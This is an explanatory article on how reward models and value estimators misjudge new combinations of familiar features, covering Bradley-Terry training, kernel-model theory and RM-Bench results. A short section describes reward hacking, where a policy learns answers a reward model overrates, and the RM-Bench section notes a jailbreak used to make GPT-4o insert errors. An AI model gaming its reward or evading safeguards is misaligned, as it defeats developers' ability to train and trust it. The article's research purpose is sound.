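# How reward models and value estimators judge new combinations of familiar features

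## What are reward models, value estimators and novel combinations of features?

A reward model is trained to give an output a score that reflects how good people would judge it to be. Developers of language models rely on reward models because a helpful or tactful answer is easy to recognise but very hard to define with a formula. A value estimator predicts how well an unfinished piece of work, such as a half-written proof or a chess position in mid-game, will turn out. Both guide a third system, the policy, which produces the outputs or actions. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, so a mistake in the score can become a mistake in behaviour.

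Reward models and value estimators learn from a finite set of examples and then have to score cases outside it. Some of those cases contain something entirely new, while others combine familiar features in a new way. For example, a response might make a familiar error in a fluent, well-formatted style, when the error and the style each appeared thousands of times in training but never together.

### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

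Developers usually build reward models as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pipeline in which developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect data on which responses people prefer, fit a reward model to those data, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The labels come from human annotators or, more cheaply, from other language models, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that use both.

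The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the response into a single number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats the trained reward model as a function from a prompt and a response to a score. Its parameters stay frozen while the policy trains, and running it takes little compute because it processes the whole response in one pass and generates no text.

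Annotators supply comparisons, though, and the reward model has to output scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength of an item is e raised to the power of its score r, this becomes:

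P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^-1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if the annotator preferred B, in which case the update raises B's score relative to A's.

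This procedure determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Scores of 7 and 6 would have produced the same 73%, and adding any constant to every score changes no prediction. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the constant cancels. So if a tax answer scores 3 and a poem scores 2, the training data give no reason to think the tax answer is better. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same freedom to add a constant for each prompt in methods that skip the separate reward model and calculate a reward from the policy.

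Annotators often rate how much better one response is than another, but common practice also discards this rating and keeps only which response they preferred. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the formula to use the rating, but Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

Two variants differ from the single-number design. A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. *mR3* (2025) does this for a pair of answers or a single answer. Rubric scoring marks an answer against a list of criteria, often written for the particular prompt, and combines the marks.

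### What a value estimator predicts

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward that a policy collects, on average, from that state onwards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far. A reward model grades the finished answer, and a value estimator predicts the grade, or the chance of success, before the answer is finished.

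Unlike the quality of a completed proof, a value estimator's forecast depends on the policy that will finish the work. The same half-written proof might have a 90% chance of success with a strong policy and a 20% chance with a weak one. A value estimator can therefore go out of date when only the policy changes.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether ordinary reward models can also serve as value estimators by showing them partial answers. Reward models built from seven base models picked the better of two responses 84% to 94% of the time when given both in full, but only 48% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing, when given the first half of each. Nikulkov then added two penalties in training, one pulling each intermediate score towards the final score and one pulling it towards the score at the next token. Half-answer accuracy rose to between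 58% and 89%, with full-answer accuracy almost unchanged, and a single model could then serve as both reward model and value estimator during policy training. The difference between the two kinds of model evidently lies in what they learn to predict, since their architecture can be identical.

In reinforcement learning, the usual value estimator is the critic, a network that trains alongside the policy and predicts the remaining reward at each point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, uses the critic to assign credit to each step. If the critic's estimate is 0.6 before a step and 0.4 after it, and the step itself earned no reward, the step gets an "advantage" of −0.2 and the update makes it less likely. A bad critic can therefore credit the wrong steps in an answer even when its final reward is accurate. Other algorithms, in the REINFORCE family, drop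 the separate critic, mainly to save memory.

Game-playing systems use a value head. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has one network with a policy head that proposes moves and a value head that estimates the result of the game from the current position. The program combines them in Monte Carlo tree search, which *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) describes as a loop. The search selects a position at the edge of the tree, adds the positions that can follow, estimates how play would go from there, and passes that estimate back to every position on the path. In the textbook version, the estimate comes from simulating the game to its end. A value head replaces the simulation with a single evaluation, so an error at one position affects the averages of all the positions above it.

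The same search works on chains of reasoning, with partial solutions in place of board positions. Besta and colleagues point out that predicted reward alone would be a poor guide there, because when only the final answer is rewarded, the correct reward for every intermediate step is zero, even though the values of those steps can differ widely.

Reasoning systems often use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model instead scores a solution by whether its final answer is right. Whether a process reward model counts as a value estimator depends on its labels. Human annotators can mark each step as correct or incorrect, but that is expensive. The cheaper method is to have a policy continue from the step several times and check the final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two versions of the label: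 the share of continuations that reach the right answer, or 1 if any of them does. If three of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.375 under the first version and 1 under the second.

Those labels measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer, which *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues is different from whether the step is correct. A true remark may do nothing to help solve the problem, and a policy that makes an arithmetic slip is still likely to reach the right answer if it reliably catches the slip two lines later. A process reward model trained on sampled continuations is a value estimator despite its name, while one trained on human labels is closer to a reward model for single steps.

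### Features, cells and novel combinations

A feature is any property of an input that can vary, such as correctness, length, tone or language. Two features with two values each form a grid of four cells, one for each combination of values.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | in the training data | in the training data |
| **Wrong** | in the training data | absent |

Suppose a weak language model wrote the responses for a set of preference pairs, and its wrong answers were always clumsy. Annotators saw many polished answers and many wrong ones, but none that were both. A polished wrong answer is then a novel combination, meaning a set of feature values that each appear in training but never together. A reward model can learn from these pairs that correct answers beat wrong ones and that polished answers beat clumsy ones. Its score for a polished wrong answer depends on how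 it extrapolates from the other three combinations of polish and correctness.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) formally defines novel combinations for classifiers. Each input has a list of attributes, and the test data contain combinations of attribute values that never occur in training, although each value does. In the paper's running example, the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on both water and land, while waterbirds on land appear only in the test data. The definition also requires that inputs with the same combination of attributes have the same distribution in training and testing, so that only the mix of combinations changes. This condition seldom holds in deployment. A newer model's polished answers differ from an older model's in many ways that nobody has listed, and errors in judging them may have several causes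 at once.

Datasets normally lack examples of some combinations of features. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) notes that a well-known set of face photographs, with 40 yes-or-no attributes, would need over a trillion images to cover every combination. Preference data fall short with far fewer features. The dataset Nikulkov used has about 80,000 pairs, so at most 160,000 responses, but eighteen yes-or-no features have 262,144 possible combinations.

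Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it now receives. Stuart Armstrong's "model splintering" is a related but broader idea, in which a system's concepts break down when the world no longer matches the setting where they were formed. A novel combination of features is one kind of distribution shift, and two other kinds look much like it.

If the preference data contain no Swahili, a Swahili answer has a feature value that was absent from reward training, and the reward model's score depends on what the underlying language model learned beforehand. If the data contain a few dozen polished wrong answers among many thousands of examples, that combination of features is rare, and developers can give those pairs more weight or collect more like them. If the data contain no polished wrong answers, the combination is new, and developers have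 no examples to reweight.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds a reward model's average error on the prompts and responses it scores once the policy has changed. That error is at most the root-mean-square error on the training distribution times a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy concentrates on regions where training data were thin. If a policy puts half its answers into a combination of features that made up 1% of the training data, and nothing else changes, the coefficient is about 5. It is about 16 if the combination made up 0.1% of the training data. If the combination was absent, the coefficient is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. The theorem excludes this last case by assuming that the training distribution covers everything the policy can produce.

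"Never seen" here means absent from the data that trained the reward model. The underlying language model has usually been trained on much more text, including plenty of polished nonsense, so a combination missing from the reward data may still have appeared in that earlier training. Only experiments can show how much that helps.

### How novel combinations reach a deployed system

Some new combinations come from the prompts. New users bring new mixtures of expertise, tone and purpose, and launching a product in another country brings languages that the annotators rarely worked with. When both responses in a pair are in the language of the prompt, any effect of language alone on their scores cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model cannot learn from the comparison that one language deserves higher scores than another (nor should it). It can learn how language changes the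 worth of other features, for instance whether a blunt tone counts against an answer more in one language than in another. Such effects, in which the worth of one feature depends on the value of another, are interactions, and the model can only learn them directly from comparisons that include the relevant combinations of features.

New tasks also create new combinations of familiar features. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that learned to score opening a drawer and then had to score closing one. The arm, the drawer and its positions between open and closed were familiar, but the new goal changed the value of each position. The researchers also moved from simulation to a physical robot, where they had no true scores for comparison and could only inspect the predictions by eye.

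Longer runs allow many more combinations of events. An agent, here a language model that uses software tools over many steps, may succeed, fail or get an ambiguous result at each step, so 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion different histories. Late in a long run, a value estimator trained on short runs will have to score states that combine familiar features, such as a failed test, a correction from the user and a half-finished edit, in ways that were absent from its training data.

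The policy is also a source of novelty, even if users and tasks stay the same, because training changes what it writes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a model that learned to score written critiques from those produced early in training may become miscalibrated on later ones. The paper proposes updating the scoring model at every iteration, before it scores the next batch.

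This kind of drift is not always harmful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small language model produced in a training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy over 100 training steps. This is encouraging, but the run was short, and an average over all answers could hide errors in a single cell.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

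In reward hacking, a policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model may overrate an answer because it misjudges a new combination of features, but it can make the same error when it only ranks existing answers and no policy exploits it. A policy can also exploit a feature that the training data covered well, such as length.

Goal misgeneralisation is a fault in the policy. The policy learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal in training, and still pursues it competently in a new setting where the two no longer coincide. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then offered them a choice between two objects, and found that shape tended to guide the choice more strongly than colour. The reward was a fixed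 rule, +1 for reaching the right object and a small penalty for every other move, so errors in a reward model cannot explain the result.

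## Why can a model that fits its training data misjudge a new combination?

### An empty cell leaves the score open

A reward model can fit every preference pair in its training data and still have no basis for scoring a combination missing from those pairs, because its score for that combination doesn't affect the training loss. Two reward models that agree on every combination in the data fit it equally well, even if one scores the missing combination −3 and the other scores it +10. This is underdetermination, also called underspecification in the machine-learning literature.

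More data of the same kind would not settle how to judge a new combination. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what an algorithm could recover from unlimited data. It groups together all the reward functions that would have produced exactly the same data, and a learning algorithm could end up with any of them. The group is small if people compare every possible pair of options and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that the choice probabilities then determine the total reward of every sequence of events, up to one added constant.

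*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training recovers the true preference probabilities for the pairs of responses compared in the data, provided some set of scores can reproduce those probabilities. This guarantee doesn't cover a combination of features that is missing from the data.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. If a policy never produces the missing combination, that combination's score doesn't affect the policy's behavior, but the ambiguity becomes a problem when the policy can produce it.

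Empty cells are also unavoidable in practice, since even 20 binary features give 1,048,576 cells, each of which would need its own entry in a full table of scores. A model that adds up one number per feature needs only 21 numbers, including a constant, and adding one for each pair of features brings the total to 211. A model needs some simplification like this to learn from a realistic amount of data, and any such simplification is a guess about the cells that the data leave empty.

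Models that fit the same training data can make different guesses about new inputs. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on responses like those in training but differed on less familiar ones. Pairs from separate pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), three visual question answering models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, so ordinary accuracy checks could not have told them apart, but they relied on different parts of the images.

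### A worked example: confident and wrong

Suppose people value four kinds of answer as follows, and the preference data contain every kind except the confident wrong one.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | 1 | 0 |
| **Confident** | 2 | −3 (absent from training) |

These values are invented but plausible, because stating an answer confidently instead of hedging makes it more useful if it is right and more harmful if it is wrong.

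The simplest way to predict the missing score is to add the effects of the two features. Starting from the hedged right answer, which scores 1, confidence adds 1 and being wrong subtracts 1, so the prediction for a confident wrong answer is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The true value is −3, so the worst of the four responses is predicted to tie with the hedged right answer. Preference data don't fix the zero point of the scores, but adding a constant to all three known scores shifts the prediction by the same constant, so the tie remains.

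Confidence adds 1 to the value of a right answer and subtracts 3 from the value of a wrong one. The difference between these effects, −4, is the interaction between confidence and correctness. Adding up the features' separate effects assumes that the interaction is zero, but the three known combinations are equally compatible with −4, 0 or +4.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the true and predicted scores imply these preferences.

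| Comparison | True chance | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged right over confident wrong | 98% | 50% |
| Hedged wrong over confident wrong | 95% | 27% |
| Confident right over confident wrong | 99% | 73% |

In the middle row, the model gets the preference backwards. In the last row, it is too unsure but still picks the right winner. A test that only compared right and wrong answers of equal confidence would therefore count the model as correct.

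The error also changes when a confident answer is better than a hedged one. Suppose a policy is right with probability q. Under the true values, a confident answer scores 2q − 3(1 − q) on average, or 5q − 3, and a hedged answer scores q, so confidence is better only when q is above 75%. Under the learned scores, a confident answer averages 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, which is always 1 more than a hedged answer. A policy that maximised the learned score would therefore sound confident even when it was guessing.

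### Why a model might add up the parts

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) shows that a broad class of models must judge a new combination by adding up the values they learned for its parts, even though these models can fit any training data.

Their theory concerns kernel models. A kernel model scores a new input x by measuring its similarity to every training example, multiplying each similarity by a learned weight, and adding the results:

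score(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here K is the similarity and the a's are the weights. This formula also describes a model that trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed representation (the numbers a network computes internally from an input). It approximates whole neural networks too, if their layers are very wide or their initial weights are large, because training then hardly changes their representations.

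The theory assumes that the representation is compositionally structured, meaning that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many feature values they share. For example, a confident right answer shares one value with a hedged right answer and none with a hedged wrong answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard this as the best case for recombining familiar features, because no accidental resemblance between particular values can cause errors.

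The theorem follows from regrouping the sum. The similarity between two inputs splits into a baseline, an amount for each single value they share, and a further amount if they share both. The score of a confident wrong answer is then made up of

- a contribution for "confident", gathered from all the confident examples in training,
- a contribution for "wrong", gathered from all the wrong examples, and
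- a contribution for "confident and wrong", gathered from examples that were both.

Training contains no examples with both features, so the contribution from their combination is a sum with no terms, which is zero. For combinations that did appear in training, this contribution can take whatever value the data require. The model can therefore reproduce every interaction in its training data and still treat a new pair of values as if they did not interact. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity, where a conjunction is a set of feature values that occur together. A system that scores features separately and adds the scores has the same assumption of no interaction built in.

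Under the theorem, a model can still judge many new combinations correctly when inputs have many features. With three features, the model can add up contributions for single values and also for any pair of values that appeared together in training. Almost every input with twenty features is new as a whole, but that alone doesn't make the model misjudge it. If training includes confident wrong answers about cooking and history, the model can learn the penalty for being confident and wrong, then apply it to an answer about tax. It cannot learn an interaction between values that never all appear together in training.

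### The memorisation leak

A kernel model may misjudge a new combination even when adding up the parts would give the correct answer. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. That solution tends to spread the credit across all the available contributions, including the one for the full combination. That contribution doesn't help with new combinations, and the contributions for the separate values end up too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorisation leak.

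The size of the leak depends on salience, the share of the representation that encodes each single feature. With two features, a salience of 0.5 each leaves nothing for the pair, so there is no leak. A salience of 0.4 each leaves 0.2 for the pair. In one task, every item has a hidden value between −4 and 4, and the model has to add the values of two items after training only on pairs in which at least one value is zero. At a salience of 0.4, the model predicts two-thirds of the correct sum for every new pair, so it predicts 4 when the correct sum is 6. If training instead includes every pair containing at least one of four suitably balanced values, the predictions rise to 0.89 of the correct sum. Very deep networks with random weights and a standard activation function (ReLU) use almost all of their representation to encode the full combination, so they behave like a look-up table.

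How the leak changes the confident-and-wrong example depends on the training signal. Suppose first that a kernel model learns from the reward values themselves, with a salience of 0.4. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs that share one value have 0.4, and inputs that share nothing have 0. The weights that fit the three known cells are about 0.29 for hedged right, 1.88 for confident right and −0.12 for hedged wrong. A confident wrong answer has a similarity of 0.4 to both confident right and hedged wrong, and 0 to hedged right, so it scores 0.4 × 1.88 − 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.71.

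That is a little closer to −3 than the original prediction of 1, but only by luck, because the leak pulls the score towards zero, which is an arbitrary point on the reward scale. Subtracting 5 from all the rewards changes no preference, but the known cells become −4, −3 and −5. Adding up the parts now gives −4 for the confident wrong answer, and the leak pulls this up to −2.82, the highest score of the four.

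If the same model learns from preference pairs, the tie remains. The confident right answer scores as far above the hedged right answer as the hedged wrong answer scores below it. Their effects on the missing combination, a confident wrong answer, therefore cancel at any salience, and the leak does not correct the error. Whether language reward models memorise whole combinations to a similar degree is an empirical question.

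### Learning from context, and the shortcut bias

A kernel model can learn some interactions even when the test combinations are new. For example, a developer might want to score news summaries by accuracy and short stories by imagination. The training data contain no text in either genre that is both inaccurate and imaginative. Such a text should get a low score as a summary and a high one as a story.

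A kernel model can represent this rule because training includes every pairing of genre with accuracy and every pairing of genre with imagination. It can give 1 to "summary and accurate", 0 to "summary and inaccurate", 1 to "story and imaginative" and 0 to "story and dull", then add up the values that apply. The sum doesn't need a term for the missing pair, inaccurate and imaginative. This is a small version of Lippl and Stachenfeld's context-dependence task, in which one component determines which of two others gives the answer.

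The rule fails if it requires a pairing of context and feature that is missing from the training data. For example, encyclopaedia entries, like summaries, need to be accurate. If the data contain no inaccurate encyclopaedia entries, the model cannot apply the penalty for inaccurate summaries to encyclopaedia entries, because a compositionally structured representation does not encode any similarity between the two genres.

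A model that can represent the right rule may not learn it. If the remaining combinations are equally common, two-thirds of the summaries in this example's training data are good and two-thirds of the stories are bad. A model that rates summaries as good and stories as bad is therefore right two-thirds of the time, and it can memorise the exceptions. It is always wrong on the missing combination, where it rates the inaccurate summary as good and the imaginative story as bad.

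Lippl and Stachenfeld observed this shortcut bias in the hardest version of their task. Each kernel model scored 100% or 0% on the new combinations, depending on how its representation divided salience between single features, pairs and full combinations. When they withheld fewer combinations, so that context alone gave the right answer only nine times in sixteen, a much wider range of models succeeded.

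A reward model trained on preference pairs avoids the genre shortcut, because any bonus for the genre applies to both responses in a pair and cancels out. Models trained on scores for single responses, including most value estimators, can still learn this shortcut. Both kinds of model can learn a shortcut based on a feature of the response.

The grid of polished and plain answers from the previous section gives an example. Suppose correct answers are worth 1, wrong ones are worth −1, polish adds nothing, and the training data contains no polished wrong answers. Adding the values of the two features would give the missing combination exactly the right value, −1. But every polished answer in the data is correct, so polish is correlated with quality. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a formula for this arrangement, and at a salience of 0.4 it gives the polished wrong answer −0.47. The same model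 trained on preference pairs would predict that people choose the polished wrong answer over the plain wrong one about 64% of the time, when they would actually have no preference.

### Do trained networks behave this way?

The theorem applies to fixed representations, but most neural networks change theirs as they learn. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore tested the predictions on three designs of image network. They combined pictures of handwritten digits or everyday objects, gave each category a hidden value, and trained the networks to output the sum of the values. They also built an image version of the context task.

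The networks largely behaved as predicted. Their responses to new combinations closely matched a formula that only adds up contributions from conjunctions seen in training. Their sums were too small in magnitude, but less so when training covered more combinations or when the pictures were further apart, which made the networks' representations less tied to particular pairs. On the context task, the networks did better than chance when few combinations were missing from training and worse than chance in the hardest version, as expected if they used a shortcut.

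This evidence has two weaknesses. The amount of shrinkage did not follow the formula exactly, because the networks' representations had changed substantially during training. More importantly, all of these tasks can be solved by adding up conjunctions seen in training. Networks might still use a more sophisticated method on tasks that can't be solved this way.

Lippl and Stachenfeld sorted items into two hidden groups and trained models to judge whether two items belonged together. Having learned that A goes with B and B goes with C, a model should infer that A goes with C. It cannot do this by adding a value for A to a value for C, because whether A is a match depends entirely on its partner. Networks that kept their initial representations failed, as the theory predicts. Networks succeeded when they started from small weights and so had to build their own representations. Their training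 favours using few internal units, so the same unit came to respond to both A with B and B with C, and it then responded correctly to A with C. A convolutional network (a standard image design) partly succeeded on handwritten digits, but not when the two digits overlapped completely.

Feature learning of this kind is an exception to the theorem, and it could help a reward model. Suppose the preference data contain many wrong answers that begin with "definitely" but none written in the calm, assured tone of a textbook. A network that learns to represent both the word and the tone as confidence can apply the penalty it learned for the word to the tone as well. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) build a theory on a similar idea in *Learning by Analogy*. They break high-level concepts into simpler ones that recur in similar contexts, and show that this allows generalisation even when the combined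 concepts affect each other in complex ways.

In both cases, though, the training data contain evidence of the rule in some other form. The three known cells of the confident-and-wrong example would look the same if the penalty were zero instead of −4, so no method of learning features can infer the penalty from them. The same small-weight networks also relied on the context shortcut in the hardest version of that task.

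### What pretraining might add

The evidence could instead come from pretraining text, which includes many complaints about experts who were certain and wrong. A language model may therefore already represent confident errors as similar to other things people dislike. Similarity would then depend on more than the number of shared features, and the theorem would no longer strictly apply. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that their theory has not yet been tested on large language models.

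They did examine 1,800 image models with learned representations that only partly met the assumption. Averaged over many tasks, the models' behaviour was still close to additive, but salience no longer predicted the size of their errors. Additivity is therefore a reasonable first guess for a pretrained model, but the exact figures in the examples above are likely to be wrong for it. The disagreements in *Helping or Herding?* also complicate the optimistic case. They suggest that pretraining influences how a reward model scores unfamiliar responses, but that separate pretraining runs can push those scores in different directions.

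Increasing model size alone has not reliably solved this problem. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish, 2023) describes earlier work in which the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on new combinations stayed flat or fell as the models grew. When models were instead shown examples in the prompt, accuracy improved with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still did better.

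More recent results are mixed. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two 2024 language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to translate commands and questions into formal code. Every word and rule in the test had appeared in training, but in different combinations. The models averaged 81% and 79% on a benchmark of database queries designed to make the new combinations as different as possible from those in training. On commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, they scored 12% and 18%.

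When the fine-tuned models made mistakes, they tended to write fragments that were common in the training data, which resembles a shortcut. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final outputs, weakened this habit and raised scores on long commands to as much as 23%. But the advantage almost disappeared when Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning had mainly taught the models to rank the correct answer first among those they could already produce.

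If "hedgehog" appears in a network's training data only as the subject of a sentence, the network often makes errors when the word is the object, even though its internal representations seem to separate words from their roles. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests one explanation, that networks may form these orderly representations only for combinations in their training data. This is still a hypothesis, supported by a thought experiment about a simple look-up table of words.

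These language tasks differ from scoring in ways that limit the comparison. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features from new combinations of objects, and notes that other research under the same name concerns combining functions or whole tasks. Scoring could well be easier in one respect, because a reward model only has to produce one number, while a model that translates commands has to produce a long output without a mistake.

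Judging new combinations from preference data is harder in another respect. In the translation tasks, the rules never change, so the training data determine the correct output for every new combination. When preference data support no particular answer, a reward model depends on whatever it absorbed in pretraining. Failure on the translation tasks therefore shows that a model can miss an answer its data support, but success is much weaker evidence about whether a reward model will be confidently wrong when its data don't determine the answer.

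*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives a condition for success that applies to both kinds of problem. When a new prompt connects familiar skills at a new point, the model can combine them consistently if training included a compatible example of that local connection, even though the prompt as a whole is new. When the paper's experiments withheld a skill from training, adding examples of the skill on its own was not enough to restore performance on deeply nested problems. The model needed examples that combined the skill with others.

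## What do language reward models get wrong when familiar features are recombined?

To test a reward model on recombined features, researchers need answers of known quality whose other features they can change one at a time. For example, they can write a right answer and a wrong one in several styles and check whether the right one still scores higher when the wrong one has the more appealing style. Several groups have run tests like this on language reward models, but most used models that others had trained and did not search the training data. It is therefore usually unclear whether a combination that fooled a model was absent from its training data or only rare.

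### RM-Bench: right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the problem. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct explanation, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct explanation.

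RM-Bench makes this kind of comparison for 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right answer and a wrong one. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the right answers and most of the wrong ones. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers to each prompt and used unit tests or an answer key to select a right one and a wrong one. For safety, the right response is to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound alarming.

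GPT-4o tends to write long answers formatted in Markdown, with headings, bold text and bullet points. Liu and colleagues kept each original answer, had GPT-4o remove the Markdown without changing the content, and then had it summarise the plain-text version. Correct chat answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 as summaries.

Pairing each of three styles of right answer with each of three styles of wrong answer gives nine comparisons. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the right answer higher.

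| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each an average over three pairings. *RM-OPD* (2026) still uses this grid of nine pairings, with nine comparisons for each of 1,198 prompts in mathematics, code and safety, or 10,782 in total.

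Good answers in preference data are often also detailed and well formatted, so a reward model can get most training pairs right by scoring substance, style or a mixture of the two. Hard accuracy tests recombination by measuring how often the model scores a plain correct answer above a polished wrong one.

A model could score 100% on this test without learning an interaction, though. The right answer should win in all nine pairings, so the model could add a value for correctness to a value for style, as long as correctness always counted for more.

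Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on hard comparisons.

A rough calculation suggests that a fixed bonus for style could explain the Skywork figures. The odds of a correct judgement were about 8.1 to 1 on easy comparisons, 3.0 to 1 on normal ones and 0.87 to 1 on hard ones. The natural logarithms of these odds are 2.1, 1.1 and −0.1, so they fall by about as much from easy to normal as from normal to hard. A fixed bonus would produce roughly this pattern if it helped the right answer in easy comparisons and the wrong answer in hard ones. These figures are averages over very different prompts, so the match may be partly luck.

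Errors depend on how well the model detects correctness as well as on the size of its style bonus. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, the same model scored 28.4% and 30.7%, even though the styles differ less there than in chat (in code, a concise correct answer is only about a quarter shorter than the Markdown version). Its average accuracy in code was 54.5%, so it could barely tell working programs from broken ones, and a weak preference for style was enough to decide the comparison. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated right from wrong responses in safety, but the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

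A model can also fail in the opposite direction. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it apparently preferred plainer answers. Ranking the top 20 models by hard accuracy alone would have put it first.

Liu and colleagues did not audit the training data of the models they tested. Strong language models often write detailed answers that contain errors, so the data probably included some polished wrong answers. These were probably either rare or labeled by annotators who had missed the errors.

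RM-Bench scores may predict how useful a reward model is in training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained on them on later tasks (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only four reward models.

### RM-Bench scores in 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since 2024. The highest score in the 2026 comparisons is from a 2025 model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists at 86.5% on hard comparisons and 92.8% on average. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for a generative reward model built on Qwen3.5-27B, but only 84.2% for a version built on a much larger Qwen model. The table also includes two generative reward models from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and some older or smaller models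 for comparison.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best in 2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on Skywork's earlier data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B (generative) | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
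| BR-RM-Qwen-8B (generative) | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained the Gemma model on version 0.2 of Skywork's open preference dataset. The model's profile is almost the same as the 2024 leader's, so developers who reuse the older kind of data get the same weakness again.

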